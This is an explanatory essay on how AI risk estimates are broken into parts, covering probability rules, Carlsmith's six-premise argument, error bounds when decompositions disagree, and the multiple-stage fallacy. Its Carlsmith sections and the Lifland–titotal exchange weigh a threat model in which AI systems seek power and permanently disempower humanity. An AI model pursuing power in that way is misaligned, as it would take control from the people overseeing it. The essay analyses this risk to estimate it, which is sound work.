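# When Different Ways of Breaking Down an AI Risk Estimate Disagree

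## How an AI risk estimate is broken into parts

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone assigns to a bad outcome from artificial intelligence, usually by a stated year, such as a 5% chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. Forecasts of when advanced AI will arrive are similar but give a date. Some forecasters give a figure for the whole event at once, which is called a direct estimate. Others split the question into parts, such as how likely companies are to build the technology, how likely it is to go wrong if they do, and how likely people are to then lose control of it, and combine the answers into one figure. A decomposition is a way of splitting a quantity into components, together with a rule for combining them.

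The technique comes from engineering. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, point to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. It was the first large-scale use of event trees and fault trees to estimate the chance of catastrophic failure in a complex engineered system. An event tree starts from a mishap, such as a loss of coolant, and branches at each safety system that might work or fail. A fault tree starts from the accident and works backwards to the component failures, human errors and outside events that could combine to cause it. Analysts use both to calculate a probability from the probabilities of smaller events, and AI risk estimates use the same arithmetic.

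### Credences in place of frequencies

A reactor engineer can often look up how frequently a kind of valve sticks. There are no past cases of an AI catastrophe on the scale of human extinction or disempowerment, but that record comes from a period before systems capable of causing one existed, so it can't be used to distinguish a 1% risk from a 40% one. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, add that outside researchers often have no access to the systems. Even the developers have no full blueprint from which to predict behaviour, because an optimisation procedure, rather than a human designer, sets the billions of internal values. Classical reactor-style analysis also assumes that analysts can list possible failures in advance, which Jackson and colleagues consider a poor fit for AI systems that operate in open-ended settings.

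So an AI risk estimate has to be a judgement. Philosophers call it a credence, meaning a person's degree of belief in a claim, stated as a probability. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A credence is specific to a person and a time, and two well-informed people can hold different ones without either having miscounted.

A person's credences must, however, be coherent, which means they obey the rules of probability, so that different ways of calculating the same quantity give the same answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with a bettor who has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its negation, and who treats her credences as fair prices. She pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she spends $105 to collect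 $100 and loses $5 whether or not the claim is true.

Credences can be coherent without being accurate. For a claim and its negation, credences of 0.75 and 0.25 are coherent, and so are 0.01 and 0.99. Coherence is still hard to achieve because it requires all of a person's credences to fit together exactly, and critics object that ordinary people cannot manage this.

### The rules, worked on one table

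As an example with made-up figures, we can sort 100 equally likely futures by whether companies build some powerful type of AI by a given year and whether a serious AI accident happens by then.

| | Accident | No accident | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System built | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| System not built | 4 | 36 | 40 |
| Total | 28 | 72 | 100 |

A conditional probability, written P(B|A), is the probability of B assuming that A has happened. If companies build the system in 60 of 100 possible futures, and an accident happens in 24 of those 60, the probability of an accident given the system is 24/60, or 40%. If an accident also happens in 4 of the 40 futures without the system, the probability of an accident without it is 4/40, or 10%.

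The chain rule gives the probability that several things all happen:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B)

Each factor is the probability of an event given that all the earlier ones happened. The probability of the system and the accident together is 60% × 40% = 24%, which matches the top-left cell. If a quarter of those 24 accidents are irreversible, the probability of all three events is 60% × 40% × 25% = 6%. Someone who instead multiplied 60% by the overall accident rate of 28% would get about 17% for the system and the accident together, which is too low because accidents in this table are much more common where the system exists.

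The law of total probability handles an event that can come about in different circumstances. Divide the futures into cases that do not overlap and leave nothing out, then add up the contribution from each:

P(B) = P(A) × P(B|A) + P(not A) × P(B|not A)

Here that is 60% × 40% + 40% × 10% = 28%, the accident column's total.

The complement rule, P(B) = 1 − P(not B), lets an analyst calculate the probability of an event from the probability of its opposite. The chance of avoiding an accident is 60% × 60% + 40% × 90% = 72%, so the chance of an accident is 28%, as before.

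Suppose two analysts want the probability that companies build the system and an accident happens. One starts with the 60% chance that companies build the system and multiplies it by the 40% chance of an accident if they do. The other starts with the 28% chance of an accident and multiplies it by the share of futures with an accident in which companies also build the system, 24/28, or about 86%. Both must get 24% because they are calculating the probability of the same cell.

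People who estimate AI risk have no such table, so they supply the numbers one at a time, from judgement. Someone might give 60% for the system and 40% for an accident given the system, then a week later give 28% for an accident and 50% for the system given an accident. Each number sounds reasonable alone, but the first pair multiplies to 24% and the second to 14%. Both products should equal the probability of the system and an accident together, so no table of futures can match all four numbers.

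Fault trees also supply the two basic forms of decomposition. In a conjunctive framing, the event happens only if all of several conditions hold. Engineers draw this as an AND gate and calculate the probability with the chain rule. Adding another required condition never raises the result. In a disjunctive framing, drawn as an OR gate, the event happens if any one of several conditions holds, so adding another sufficient route never lowers the result. For example, if two independent routes to disaster each have a 10% probability, the chance of escaping both is 90% × 90% = 81%, so the risk is 19%.

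### Carlsmith's six premises

Much of the later argument about decomposing AI risk starts from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith examined the worry that capable AI systems with badly chosen objectives would seek power over people, since power helps with almost any objective. He broke this worry into six premises, which would all have to be true by 2070, and gave each a credence assuming the earlier ones hold.

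1. *It becomes possible and affordable to build the systems in question: 65%.* Carlsmith calls them APS systems, for advanced, planning and strategically aware. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans using a model of the world, and that model represents fairly accurately what gaining power over humans would lead to. The 65% was his own forecast of AI progress as of 2021, and he encouraged readers to substitute theirs.
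2. *There are strong incentives to build them: 80%.* Planning and strategic awareness look useful or necessary for many jobs. The remaining 20% comes mainly from the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do those jobs well enough.
3. *Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.* This is a claim about relative difficulty. Developers search for systems that score well on measured behaviour and do not directly control their objectives, which pushes the figure up. Ordinary testing should expose many bad systems before release, and liability and regulation make doubtful ones less tempting, which pushes it down.
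4. *Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.* That is roughly six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Carlsmith's doubts rest largely on the smaller incidents he expected to come first, which would give people a chance to react.
5. *The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers roughly all of humanity: 40%.* A trillion dollars of damage is still a long way from this, and the world might act in time.
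6. *The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe: 95%.* The term, which Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Toby Ord, means roughly an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to human civilisation. He admitted to not having thought about this premise very much.

The chain rule does the rest.

| Premise | Credence, given the earlier premises | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
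| Feasible to build | 65% | 65% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 52% |
| Safe systems much harder | 40% | 21% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| Humanity disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The 40% in the middle column is Carlsmith's probability that AI would disempower humanity if safe systems were much harder to build and power-seeking systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage. His probability that every step would happen, ending in disempowerment, was the 5.4% in the right-hand column.

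Carlsmith's final 5% covers only power-seeking AI, so it leaves out disasters in which people misuse AI or AI goes wrong without seeking power. Even for power-seeking AI it is a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen with one of the premises false. For example, someone might build an APS system out of scientific curiosity, with no strong incentive to do so. By the law of total probability, the probability of catastrophe in such cases must be added to the 5%. Carlsmith thought this might add a percentage point or two. He also listed some biases that are common in many-step arguments, and in an appendix he reworked the argument with fewer premises and in terms of avoiding catastrophe.

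In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note that raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The note doesn't give new credences for the separate premises, but modest changes would be enough to produce that increase. For example, raising the two 40% figures to 57% each, with the other four unchanged, takes the product from 5.1% to 10.4%. In November 2025, on leaving Open Philanthropy for the AI company Anthropic, Carlsmith put a "double-digit" probability on AI destroying humanity's entire future. This is not an update of the earlier estimate, because it has no 2070 deadline and is not limited to power-seeking.

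### Why two figures can differ

Sometimes two people use the same decomposition but disagree about the world. A reader who accepts five of Carlsmith's credences but puts 80% on safe systems being much harder to build ends up at 10%, twice his answer. Both sets of credences can be coherent, and the decomposition helps them see which part of the world to argue about. Carlsmith's own 2021 and 2022 estimates differ in much the same way.

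One person can also accept a model's structure but be unsure about the numerical values of its inputs, which Bates calls parameter uncertainty in *Dissolving AI Risk*. When Carlsmith tried low-end and high-end values for his premises, the product ran from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whichever considerations were on his mind. All of these figures come from multiplying the probabilities of the same six premises. The expert estimates in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) have the same limit. Each expert gives a best guess and a confidence interval for every parameter, but the intervals only express uncertainty "within the bounds of the model", so they don't account for routes to disaster that the model omits.

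Structural uncertainty is doubt about which components a model should have and how they combine. *Estimating the Health Effects of Greenhouse Gas Mitigation Strategies* gives an example from research on air pollution. Whether harm rises steadily with exposure or begins only above some threshold is a structural question. If a modeller chooses a curve with a threshold, where that threshold lies is a question about a parameter. According to the glossary *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, analysts examine parameter uncertainty by running a model over a range of input values, and structural uncertainty by comparing models with different structures.

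Two decompositions disagree, in the strict sense, when different structures give different answers for the same quantity. In the clearest case, one person makes both estimates from the same evidence. She assigns probabilities to Carlsmith's six premises and gets 5%. Then she breaks down the same event, with the same deadline, in a different way and gets 15%.

Anyone drawing a conclusion from such a gap should first check that both estimates are of the same quantity. Dividing Carlsmith's 5.1% by his 65% for feasibility gives about 8%, his implied risk if APS systems become feasible to build. Someone could therefore quote both 5% and 8% without contradicting themselves. Published estimates are harder to compare because, as Jackson and colleagues observe, researchers on catastrophic AI risk dispute both the structure of the scenarios and the values of the key parameters. Two figures can differ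 in both ways at once.

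## What a gap between two decompositions proves

Take the forecaster who gets 5% from Carlsmith's six premises and 15% from a different breakdown of the same event. She has contradicted herself if three things are true:

1. Both decompositions estimate the same quantity.
2. Both combine their components by a valid rule, such as the chain rule.
3. She relied on the same information both times.

Her numbers are then inconsistent, and she has to give up at least one. To attribute the gap to something more lasting than a temporary lapse, such as a route to disaster she left out, she needs a fourth premise that the gap is larger than ordinary variation in her judgement would produce.

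None of this shows her which number to give up. Corrada-Emmanuel, Parker and Bharadwaj (2024), in *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers*, work out the same kind of inference for two systems that sort items into two classes when the correct answers are unknown. If the systems disagree on 20 of 100 items, exactly one is wrong each time, so one of them must have made at least 10 mistakes. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) compares such a test to a smoke alarm, which gives no information about what caused a fire or how to put it out.

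### False alarms

A gap between two estimates is a false alarm if no mistaken credence caused it. The estimates may have different deadlines. If the yearly risk is constant from 2026 and adds up to 5% by 2070, it reaches about 8% by 2100. They may also define the outcome differently, since one might count only human extinction and the other any permanent loss of control, which people could survive. Different conditions can also cause a gap. An estimate that assumes no war or pandemic interrupts AI development first will usually be higher than one that doesn't.

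It is easy to overlook the conditions attached to probabilities in a decomposition. In his six-premise argument, Carlsmith puts 40% on safe systems being much harder to build, assuming strong incentives to build APS systems. In a three-premise version, he puts 35% on the same claim without assuming those incentives. Given his 80% probability for the incentives, the two figures are consistent if he would put 15% on the claim without them, because 80% × 40% + 20% × 15% = 35%.

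A forecaster can also start from good credences and combine them badly, for example by using an overall accident rate where the chain rule requires a conditional one. Leaving out a branch has a similar effect. For example, Carlsmith's six premises don't cover some power-seeking catastrophes that another decomposition would count.

Sometimes the multiplication itself is wrong. In *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of William MacAskill's book, the forecaster Eli Lifland (2022) gave his own credences for Carlsmith's premises as 80%, 85%, 75%, 90%, 80% and 95%, and reported a product of 44%. He had left out one of the 80s, and the post had collected about thirty comments before a reader multiplied the numbers again and got 35%.

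The requirement of equal information is hard to check. If she made one estimate in March and the other in September, she may have learned something in between. Even on a single afternoon, working through the stages can remind her of considerations she overlooked in the first estimate. She can deal with this by finishing both estimates and then asking whether she still stands by every number. If she does, the estimates contradict each other; otherwise, she has changed her mind and no longer holds the earlier one.

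### The smallest error a gap allows

Let *t* be the correct probability, leaving aside for now what "correct" means. Let *a* be the lower estimate, *b* the higher one, and *r* = *b*/*a* the factor between them.

If *t* lies between the two estimates, the lower one is too small by a factor of *t*/*a* and the higher one too large by a factor of *b*/*t*. Multiply these two factors and *t* cancels:

(*t*/*a*) × (*b*/*t*) = *b*/*a* = *r*

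If *t* lies between the two estimates, their error factors multiply to *r*. Those factors cannot both be smaller than √*r*, so at least one estimate is off by a factor of √*r* or more. If *t* lies outside that range, the farther estimate is off by a factor of more than *r*, so the bound still holds.

For estimates of 5% and 15%, *r* is 3 and √*r* is about 1.73. The larger of the two errors is smallest if the correct answer is 8.7%, which makes both estimates wrong by a factor of √*r*. If the correct answer is 15%, one estimate is correct and the other is off by a factor of 3. If it is 2%, they are off by factors of 2.5 and 7.5.

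The factor by which two estimates differ depends on whether the forecaster estimates the chance that an event happens or the chance that it doesn't. Estimates of 90% and 95% for a catastrophe differ by a factor of only 1.06, but the corresponding estimates for avoiding it, 10% and 5%, differ by a factor of two.

With more than two estimates, it is easier to work with squared errors in percentage points. If *m* is the mean of the estimates *x*, then

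average of (*x* − *t*)² = (*m* − *t*)² + average of (*x* − *m*)²

*Generalized Ambiguity Decomposition for Understanding Ensemble Diversity* (2013) includes a short proof, which starts by writing each error, *x* − *t*, as (*x* − *m*) + (*m* − *t*) and squaring it. This gives the two squares in the formula plus a cross term, 2(*x* − *m*)(*m* − *t*). The cross terms vanish in the average because deviations from a mean always sum to zero.

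The last term in the formula is the variance of the estimates, which anyone can calculate without knowing *t*. Since (*m* − *t*)² can't be negative, the average squared error is at least as large as the variance. Suppose three decompositions give 2%, 6% and 13%. Their mean is 7% and their variance is about 20.7, so their typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is at least 4.5 percentage points. If the correct answer is 10%, the errors are 8, 4 and 3 points. Their squares average 29.7, which is the variance of 20.7 plus the mean's squared error of 9.

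Machine-learning researchers mostly use this identity to argue for averaging. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), which credits the result to a 1994 paper by Krogh and Vedelsby, explains that the squared error of the mean forecast is smaller than the average squared error of the individual forecasts by exactly their variance. But the variance doesn't limit the error of the mean itself. If the correct answer in the example were 40%, the mean would be 33 points too low, but the variance of the three estimates would be the same.

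The identity gives √*r* again when applied to the logarithms of two estimates that differ by a factor of *r*. Each logarithm is half the gap from the midpoint, and half the gap in logarithms corresponds to a factor of √*r* in the estimates. *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning* (2023) extends the identity to several other ways of scoring errors. One is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. In that case, a geometric mean rescaled to sum to one replaces the ordinary mean.

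### What "error" means for a one-off event

An AI catastrophe by 2070 will either happen or not, so if *t* is the outcome, it is 100% or 0%, and every estimate in between is wrong. That standard is harsh, because someone who gives 10% to each of ten events, one of which happens, has done well, yet all ten of her estimates would count as wrong. Alternatively, *t* could be an objective chance, like the chance that a radioactive atom decays in the next hour. Nobody knows whether an AI catastrophe has such a chance, and there is no way to measure it if it does.

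Lifland needed a substitute because he wanted to call MacAskill's 3% estimate of the chance of an AI takeover this century too low. He defined an estimate as too low if an ideal reasoning process would produce a higher one. In this process, a hundred or so very reasonable people, such as forecasters with excellent records, plus many open-minded experts, get something like a thousand years to settle on a best guess while time stops for everyone else. They may think about the evidence that exists today but may not collect more.

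Lifland at first added that anyone giving an estimate must think it equally likely to be too high or too low. Lukas Finnveden showed in a comment that this is wrong, and Lifland withdrew the claim. Suppose someone expects the ideal group to end up near 0% with 90% probability and at 30% with 10% probability. Her own estimate should then be 3%, even though she is fairly sure that the group would go lower. So under Lifland's definition, not having a thousand years to think can be enough to put a sensible estimate far from the correct one.

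The ideal group might also fail to agree, or two such groups might settle on different figures. Philosophers dispute whether a body of evidence always supports exactly one credence. If it doesn't, two people could look at the same evidence, differ by a factor of three and both be reasonable. That doesn't make the forecaster with 5% and 15% reasonable, because both numbers are hers. Her incoherence is a fault whatever *t* is, and even if there is no *t*, although the size of her error depends on there being a correct answer.

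There is some evidence that incoherent forecasters are also less accurate. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) tested forecasting systems built on AI models of that year by separately asking each system logically related questions, such as the probability of one event, of a second event given the first, and of both. More consistent systems had better Brier scores, which measure the average squared difference between forecast and outcome. The correlation between consistency and Brier score was above 0.9 for some checks, including ones on conditional probabilities, but other checks gave little signal. The questions resolved within a few months, so Paleka and colleagues could only hypothesise that the link extends to longer horizons.

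### How large a gap noise produces

Neither people nor language models give exactly the same answer to the same question every time. Paleka and colleagues therefore measure how inconsistent two forecasts are by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. They count a failure when this score reaches 0.01, which is about the score for giving two rival parties 50% and 60% chances of winning the same election. A forecaster who gives a 5% chance to a catastrophe and 90% to avoiding it would just pass, but if she lowered the 90% to 85%, she would score about 0.03 and fail.

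That limit is too strict for a product of several guesses, because the noise in each guess affects the result. Errors in a product multiply, so they are easier to handle as natural logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. Suppose each of six components has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.25 in its logarithm. One standard deviation is then a factor of e^0.25, or about 1.28, so a component with a settled value of 40% would often come out anywhere from 31% to 51%.

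Because the variances of independent errors add, the logarithm of the whole product has a standard deviation of √6 × 0.25, or about 0.61, which corresponds to a factor of 1.8. The difference between the logarithms of two such products includes twelve errors, so its standard deviation is √12 × 0.25, or about 0.87, which corresponds to a factor of about 2.4. Noise alone would therefore make two estimates differ by more than a factor of 2.4 in about a third of cases.

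| Gap between two six-part estimates | How often noise alone gives a gap this large | At least one estimate is off by |
|---|---|---|
| Factor of 2 | 42% | Factor of 1.4 |
| Factor of 3 | 20% | Factor of 1.7 |
| Factor of 5 | 6% | Factor of 2.2 |
| Factor of 10 | 0.8% | Factor of 3.2 |

Noise alone would produce the forecaster's threefold gap one time in five. At least one of her estimates is still off by a factor of at least 1.7, because noise is also error, but she can't conclude much about the structure of either decomposition. This kind of comparison would not have revealed Lifland's mistake, which made his answer too high by a factor of 1.25.

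The results depend on the assumed value of 0.25. A component of 95% can't come out 28% too high, so products with several components near 100% are less noisy than the table implies. If only four of the six components vary, the typical gap shrinks from a factor of 2.4 to 2. Shared errors are a larger concern because they widen the gap. If a gloomy mood pushes every component up together, the errors no longer partly cancel. In the extreme case, where all six components share one error within a sitting, two sittings typically differ by a factor of about 8. The tenfold swing in Carlsmith's own central estimate looks more like shared errors than independent ones.

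Repeating the estimates helps separate noise from structure. If the forecaster works through each decomposition on four separate occasions and averages the logarithms of the results, the typical gap from independent noise falls from a factor of 2.4 to about 1.5. She will probably remember her earlier answers, though, which makes the repeats less independent than this calculation assumes.

### Missed alarms

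Two decompositions can share an error and still agree. Suppose both of the forecaster's decompositions start from a 60% chance that companies build the dangerous kind of system, when the correct figure is 20%. Both answers are then three times too high, but they can match exactly. Agreement therefore puts no upper limit on the error, even though a gap does establish a minimum. Likewise, *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts* states that logic alone can never reveal that classifiers are wrong when they agree.

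Recent tests of language models show how common shared errors can be. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) gave multiple-choice legal questions to a range of models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one of 15 models had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, but their majority vote was right on only 84.3%, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found a similar pattern on other tests. On one of them, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models also tended to have more correlated errors, so replacing weak models with strong ones doesn't make their errors more independent.

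A forecaster can also create agreement by adjusting her numbers. Carlsmith put his argument into four formats: the original six premises, a version with three, and a "positive" version of each in which things go well. All four imply a risk of about 5%. This agreement is a weaker check than it appears, because Carlsmith had tried to make his probabilities consistent across the formats. He also doubted that the exercise did much against bias, since he was by then used to thinking in terms of the six premises. Each credence in a positive version is exactly 100% minus its counterpart in the negative version, so the two had to agree. The three-premise version could have disagreed with the original, but it reuses the 65% for feasibility, so it couldn't have exposed a mistake in that number.

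Paleka and colleagues automated this kind of adjustment. Their program takes a language model's forecasts, generates related questions, and shifts the answers until they no longer contradict each other. This made the forecasts more consistent on the checks the program worked on, but not on other checks, and it did not make them more accurate. The result is compatible with the earlier correlation between consistency and accuracy, because good forecasters tend to be consistent as a result of understanding the subject, and adjusting numbers until they agree adds no understanding.

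### Routes that can fail separately

Agreement is still sometimes good evidence, and philosophers of science have studied when it is. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* (1966), the biologist Richard Levins noted that every usable model of a living population contains false simplifications. He recommended treating the same question with several models that simplify in different ways. A result that appears in all of them probably doesn't depend on any one simplification, and he called such a result robust.

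One of Levins's examples is the claim that species in an uncertain environment evolve to use a broad range of conditions. He derived it from two models. One allows only a few distinct environments and the other a continuous range, and they differ in how they relate fitness in one environment to fitness in another. But both assume that evolution moves towards the best possible population, and they leave out genetics. Levins saw that this shared assumption could be producing the agreement, so he built a third model with an explicit genetic mechanism and derived the same claim.

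He also gave a counterexample. Two standard models of population growth both imply that species with a high natural growth rate have smaller average populations. They agree because in both models a high growth rate also makes an overcrowded population crash faster, an effect nobody had meant the growth-rate term to include. Adding outside predators to the simpler model can reverse the result.

The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981) put the idea into numbers in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*. If each step in a chain of reasoning has an independent 10% chance of being faulty, a six-step chain is sound with probability 0.9⁶, or 53%. Three such chains that reach the same conclusion with no steps in common all fail about 10% of the time. If all three share one step, the chance that they all fail rises to about 16%, and adding more chains that use the same step can never bring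 it below 10%. Wimsatt's calculation treats a conclusion as safe if any one route to it is sound, which suits proofs better than probability estimates, but a shared step has the same effect in both.

Wimsatt also described a case in which agreement between models misled biologists. Group selection is the idea that natural selection acts on whole groups as well as on individuals. Almost all of the twelve mathematical models that Michael Wade reviewed in 1978 implied that it should rarely matter. But in Wade's experiments with flour beetles, group selection outweighed individual selection acting in the opposite direction. When he re-examined the models, he found five common assumptions that were unrealistic and unfavourable to group selection. Every model made at least three of these assumptions, and five models made all of them. The models were not independent, even though the people who built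 them included both supporters and sceptics of group selection.

The kind of independence that matters is hard to define. Schupbach, in *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence*, argues that the usual definitions in terms of probability miss it, and prefers an approach based on eliminating rival explanations. On that approach, a second decomposition supports the first to the extent that it rules out some other reason for the first result. If the worry is that a long list of stages has pushed the answer down, agreement with a short list is useful evidence against that, but it is no evidence against an error in a component that both lists contain. Even good agreement leaves room for doubt, and according to *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, Levins never meant his method as a guarantee of truth.

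### A proposal to use many decompositions

In September 2022, in the comments under his review, Lifland proposed applying something like this to AI risk. A commenter, titotal, found it suspicious that all six of his credences fell between 75% and 95%, although the questions were so different. Lifland answered that Carlsmith had taken a claim he already thought plausible and split it into steps that must all happen, so high credences for the steps were not surprising. He worried more about the bias that such a list can introduce. He wrote that it would be a "really cool exercise" to break AI risk down in many different ways, forecast each version and try to reconcile the results.

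The next day titotal welcomed the idea and gave a reason to expect gaps. In titotal's view, it would be very hard to build an AI with no damaging flaws, but very easy to build one that poses no existential threat. Someone with that view who used Carlsmith's format might assign high probabilities to the first four premises and a tiny one to the fifth, which looks odd. A decomposition organised around the difference between damaging and world-ending failures would make the same opinion look natural. People choose components based on what they think the key questions are, so two people's favourite decompositions may already reflect their disagreement.

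titotal also pointed out that errors in the steps are likely to be related. If some obstacle kept AI merely very good instead of overpowering, four of the six probabilities would fall together. And a forecaster who doubled every step would overestimate the product by a factor of 64. Lifland agreed that such errors could push an estimate up as well as down.

The same problem affects the proposed exercise. Ten decompositions that all rely on one person's belief about how powerful AI will become would share any mistake in that belief, and might still agree closely. Lifland and titotal went on to try reasoning from historical precedent, which looks more independent. Lifland suggested asking how often more intelligent beings have disempowered less intelligent ones, which suggests a high risk. titotal suggested asking how often the side that starts a war with vastly more weapons, people and resources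 wins it, which suggests a low one. To choose between those precedents, a forecaster has to judge how much intelligence matters compared with numbers and weapons, and Carlsmith's fifth premise requires much the same judgement.

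## The multiple-stage fallacy

In a 2016 Facebook post, *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Eliezer Yudkowsky had already named the bias that worried Lifland. He described how to make almost any event look improbable by listing several stages that must happen first, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities. Yudkowsky, an early proponent of the view that AI could wipe out humanity, advised against using the method at all. If he is right, a forecaster who gets 5% from Carlsmith's six premises and 15% from another breakdown should distrust the 5%.

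### Silver's six stages

In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument on the explanatory site Arbital, lists the six stages that Silver thought Trump had to pass: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at most a 50% chance of passing each stage, and 0.5⁶ is about 1.6%.

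By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and prediction markets gave him about a 74% chance of the nomination. Silver's figures of 50% for each of the last two stages implied 25%. Yudkowsky objected to those two figures, though he did not think a low estimate in August 2015 was foolish. A candidate who had already passed four stages had better than even odds at each of the others, and the market price fitted something more like 90% and 80%.

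Replacing Silver's 25% for the last two stages with the market's 74% raises his overall estimate from 1.6% to 4.6%. But the 74% doesn't quite fit Silver's calculation, because traders in March knew how large Trump's victories had been and which rivals remained, whereas Silver had to average over all the ways Trump might pass four stages. Silver's total may also have been right and only the split wrong. If Trump's chance of passing the first four stages was 2.1%, rather than the 6.25% that Silver's figures imply, multiplying by 74% gives 1.6% again. Trump went on to win the nomination, but a single result can't show whether 2% or 5% was the better forecast.

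### Updating on the earlier stages

Yudkowsky mainly objected that people multiply overall probabilities where the chain rule requires conditional ones. He suspected that Silver had pictured the delegate race as it looked in August 2015, without asking what else would probably be true if Trump got that far.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong gave an extreme example. A jar contains jelly beans that are all red, all green or all blue, and you don't know which. The probability of drawing 100 blue beans is 1/3, because if the first bean is blue, the rest must be too, so the probability for each later bean is 1. Someone who used 1/3 for every bean would get about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁸.

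The stages of an election are less closely linked, but the effect can still be large. Suppose that in August 2015 there was an 80% chance that Trump's support was shallow and a 20% chance that it was solid. Shallow support would give him a 40% chance of passing each stage, and solid support would give him 90%. As of August, his chance of passing any one stage is 80% × 40% + 20% × 90% = 50%, the same as Silver's figure. But each stage he passes makes it more likely that his support is solid.

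| Stage | Chance that support is solid, given earlier successes | Chance of passing | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 36% | 58% | 29% |
| 3 | 56% | 68% | 20% |
| 4 | 74% | 77% | 15% |
| 5 | 86% | 83% | 13% |
| 6 | 94% | 87% | 11% |

Trump's chance of passing all six stages is then 11%, about seven times the 1.6% that comes from multiplying six 50% figures. Once he has passed four stages, his chance of passing the last two is 72%, close to the market price. The inputs are made up, so this shows only that a hidden common cause could produce a gap of this size.

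A forecaster who knows the rule may still apply it poorly. Yudkowsky thought that people change their minds much less when they imagine a surprising success than when they watch it happen. His other example was a blog post by Jeff Kaufman, which he called "absolutely ridiculous and egregious". Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics would work for him, meaning that an organisation would freeze him after death and future technology would revive him.

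Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, replied that his figures were conditional, and that a footnote in the original post had explained this. For example, his probability that the cryonics organisation would go out of business covered only futures in which society had not collapsed first. He had also given a low probability to a simulation of his brain being too expensive to run, because a world that could simulate brains would probably have very cheap computers. He agreed, though, that it is really hard to imagine having seen several surprising things happen, and counted this as a weakness of the method.

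One commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed how hard it is to condition each step's probability on the earlier steps succeeding. Kaufman's figures implied only about a 3% chance that the freezing and storage would go well. If they did go well, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become big and successful, which would also improve the odds at most of the later stages. To condition properly, Kaufman would have had to look for such explanations at each of about thirty steps.

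*Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023), a LessWrong post, argues that the method gives low answers mainly because people underestimate correlation. It uses the credences that reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave to his six premises. For 13 of the 15 pairs of premises, reviewers who gave a higher credence to one premise also tended to give a higher credence to the other. If each pair were an independent coin toss, at least 13 would show this pattern only 0.4% of the time. But the pairs share premises, so they are not independent, and the post recommends putting almost no weight on the calculation.

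The pattern also reflects differences between people, which are not the same as links between events. Someone who expects technology to advance in sudden jumps may think both that safe systems will be hard to build and that a takeover will succeed. Whether one forecaster should link the two premises depends on how unsure she is about sudden jumps. If she is unsure, learning that safe systems are much harder to build gives her some evidence for jumps and should raise her probability of a takeover.

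She should also take account of who would have predicted the earlier stages. *Multiple stages of fallacy* compares her to a trader who bets against the market on Microsoft, Walmart and Pfizer on successive days and loses each time. By Thursday the trader should hesitate to bet against the market on Boeing, despite having learned nothing about Boeing. Likewise, if a sceptic imagines the first three stages happening, she is imagining that less sceptical people were right three times, so she should move towards their figure for the fourth. The post supports this with a theorem about an idealised reasoner. As more claims from one simple source turn out true, the reasoner's probability for the next claim approaches 100%. The theorem only describes the limit, so it doesn't give a probability for a sixth stage.

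Earlier successes don't always make later ones more likely. In a comment on *generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, a LessWrong dialogue about whether AI developers can avoid a fatal mistake, a reader described a team that fixes three problems in a row, each only after it appears. That record is a reason to doubt that the team will prevent a fourth problem in advance. Carlsmith's fourth premise could work this way, because a trillion dollars of damage might provoke a response that makes human disempowerment less likely. A forecaster who overlooks this kind of link gets a product that is too high.

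### Reluctance to give high probabilities

Yudkowsky also thought that people prefer probabilities near the middle of the scale. If they rarely give a stage more than 80% or 90%, a long enough list of stages will make anything look unlikely.

| Probability of each stage | Six stages | Ten stages |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 26% | 11% |
| 70% | 12% | 2.8% |

Multiplying the stages' probabilities is valid in itself. If ten conditions each have an 80% chance, given the earlier ones, there is an 11% chance that all ten hold. The mistake is to give 80% to a stage that deserves 97%, and it matters more in longer arguments, such as a ten-stage case that transformative AI by 2043 is less than 1% likely.

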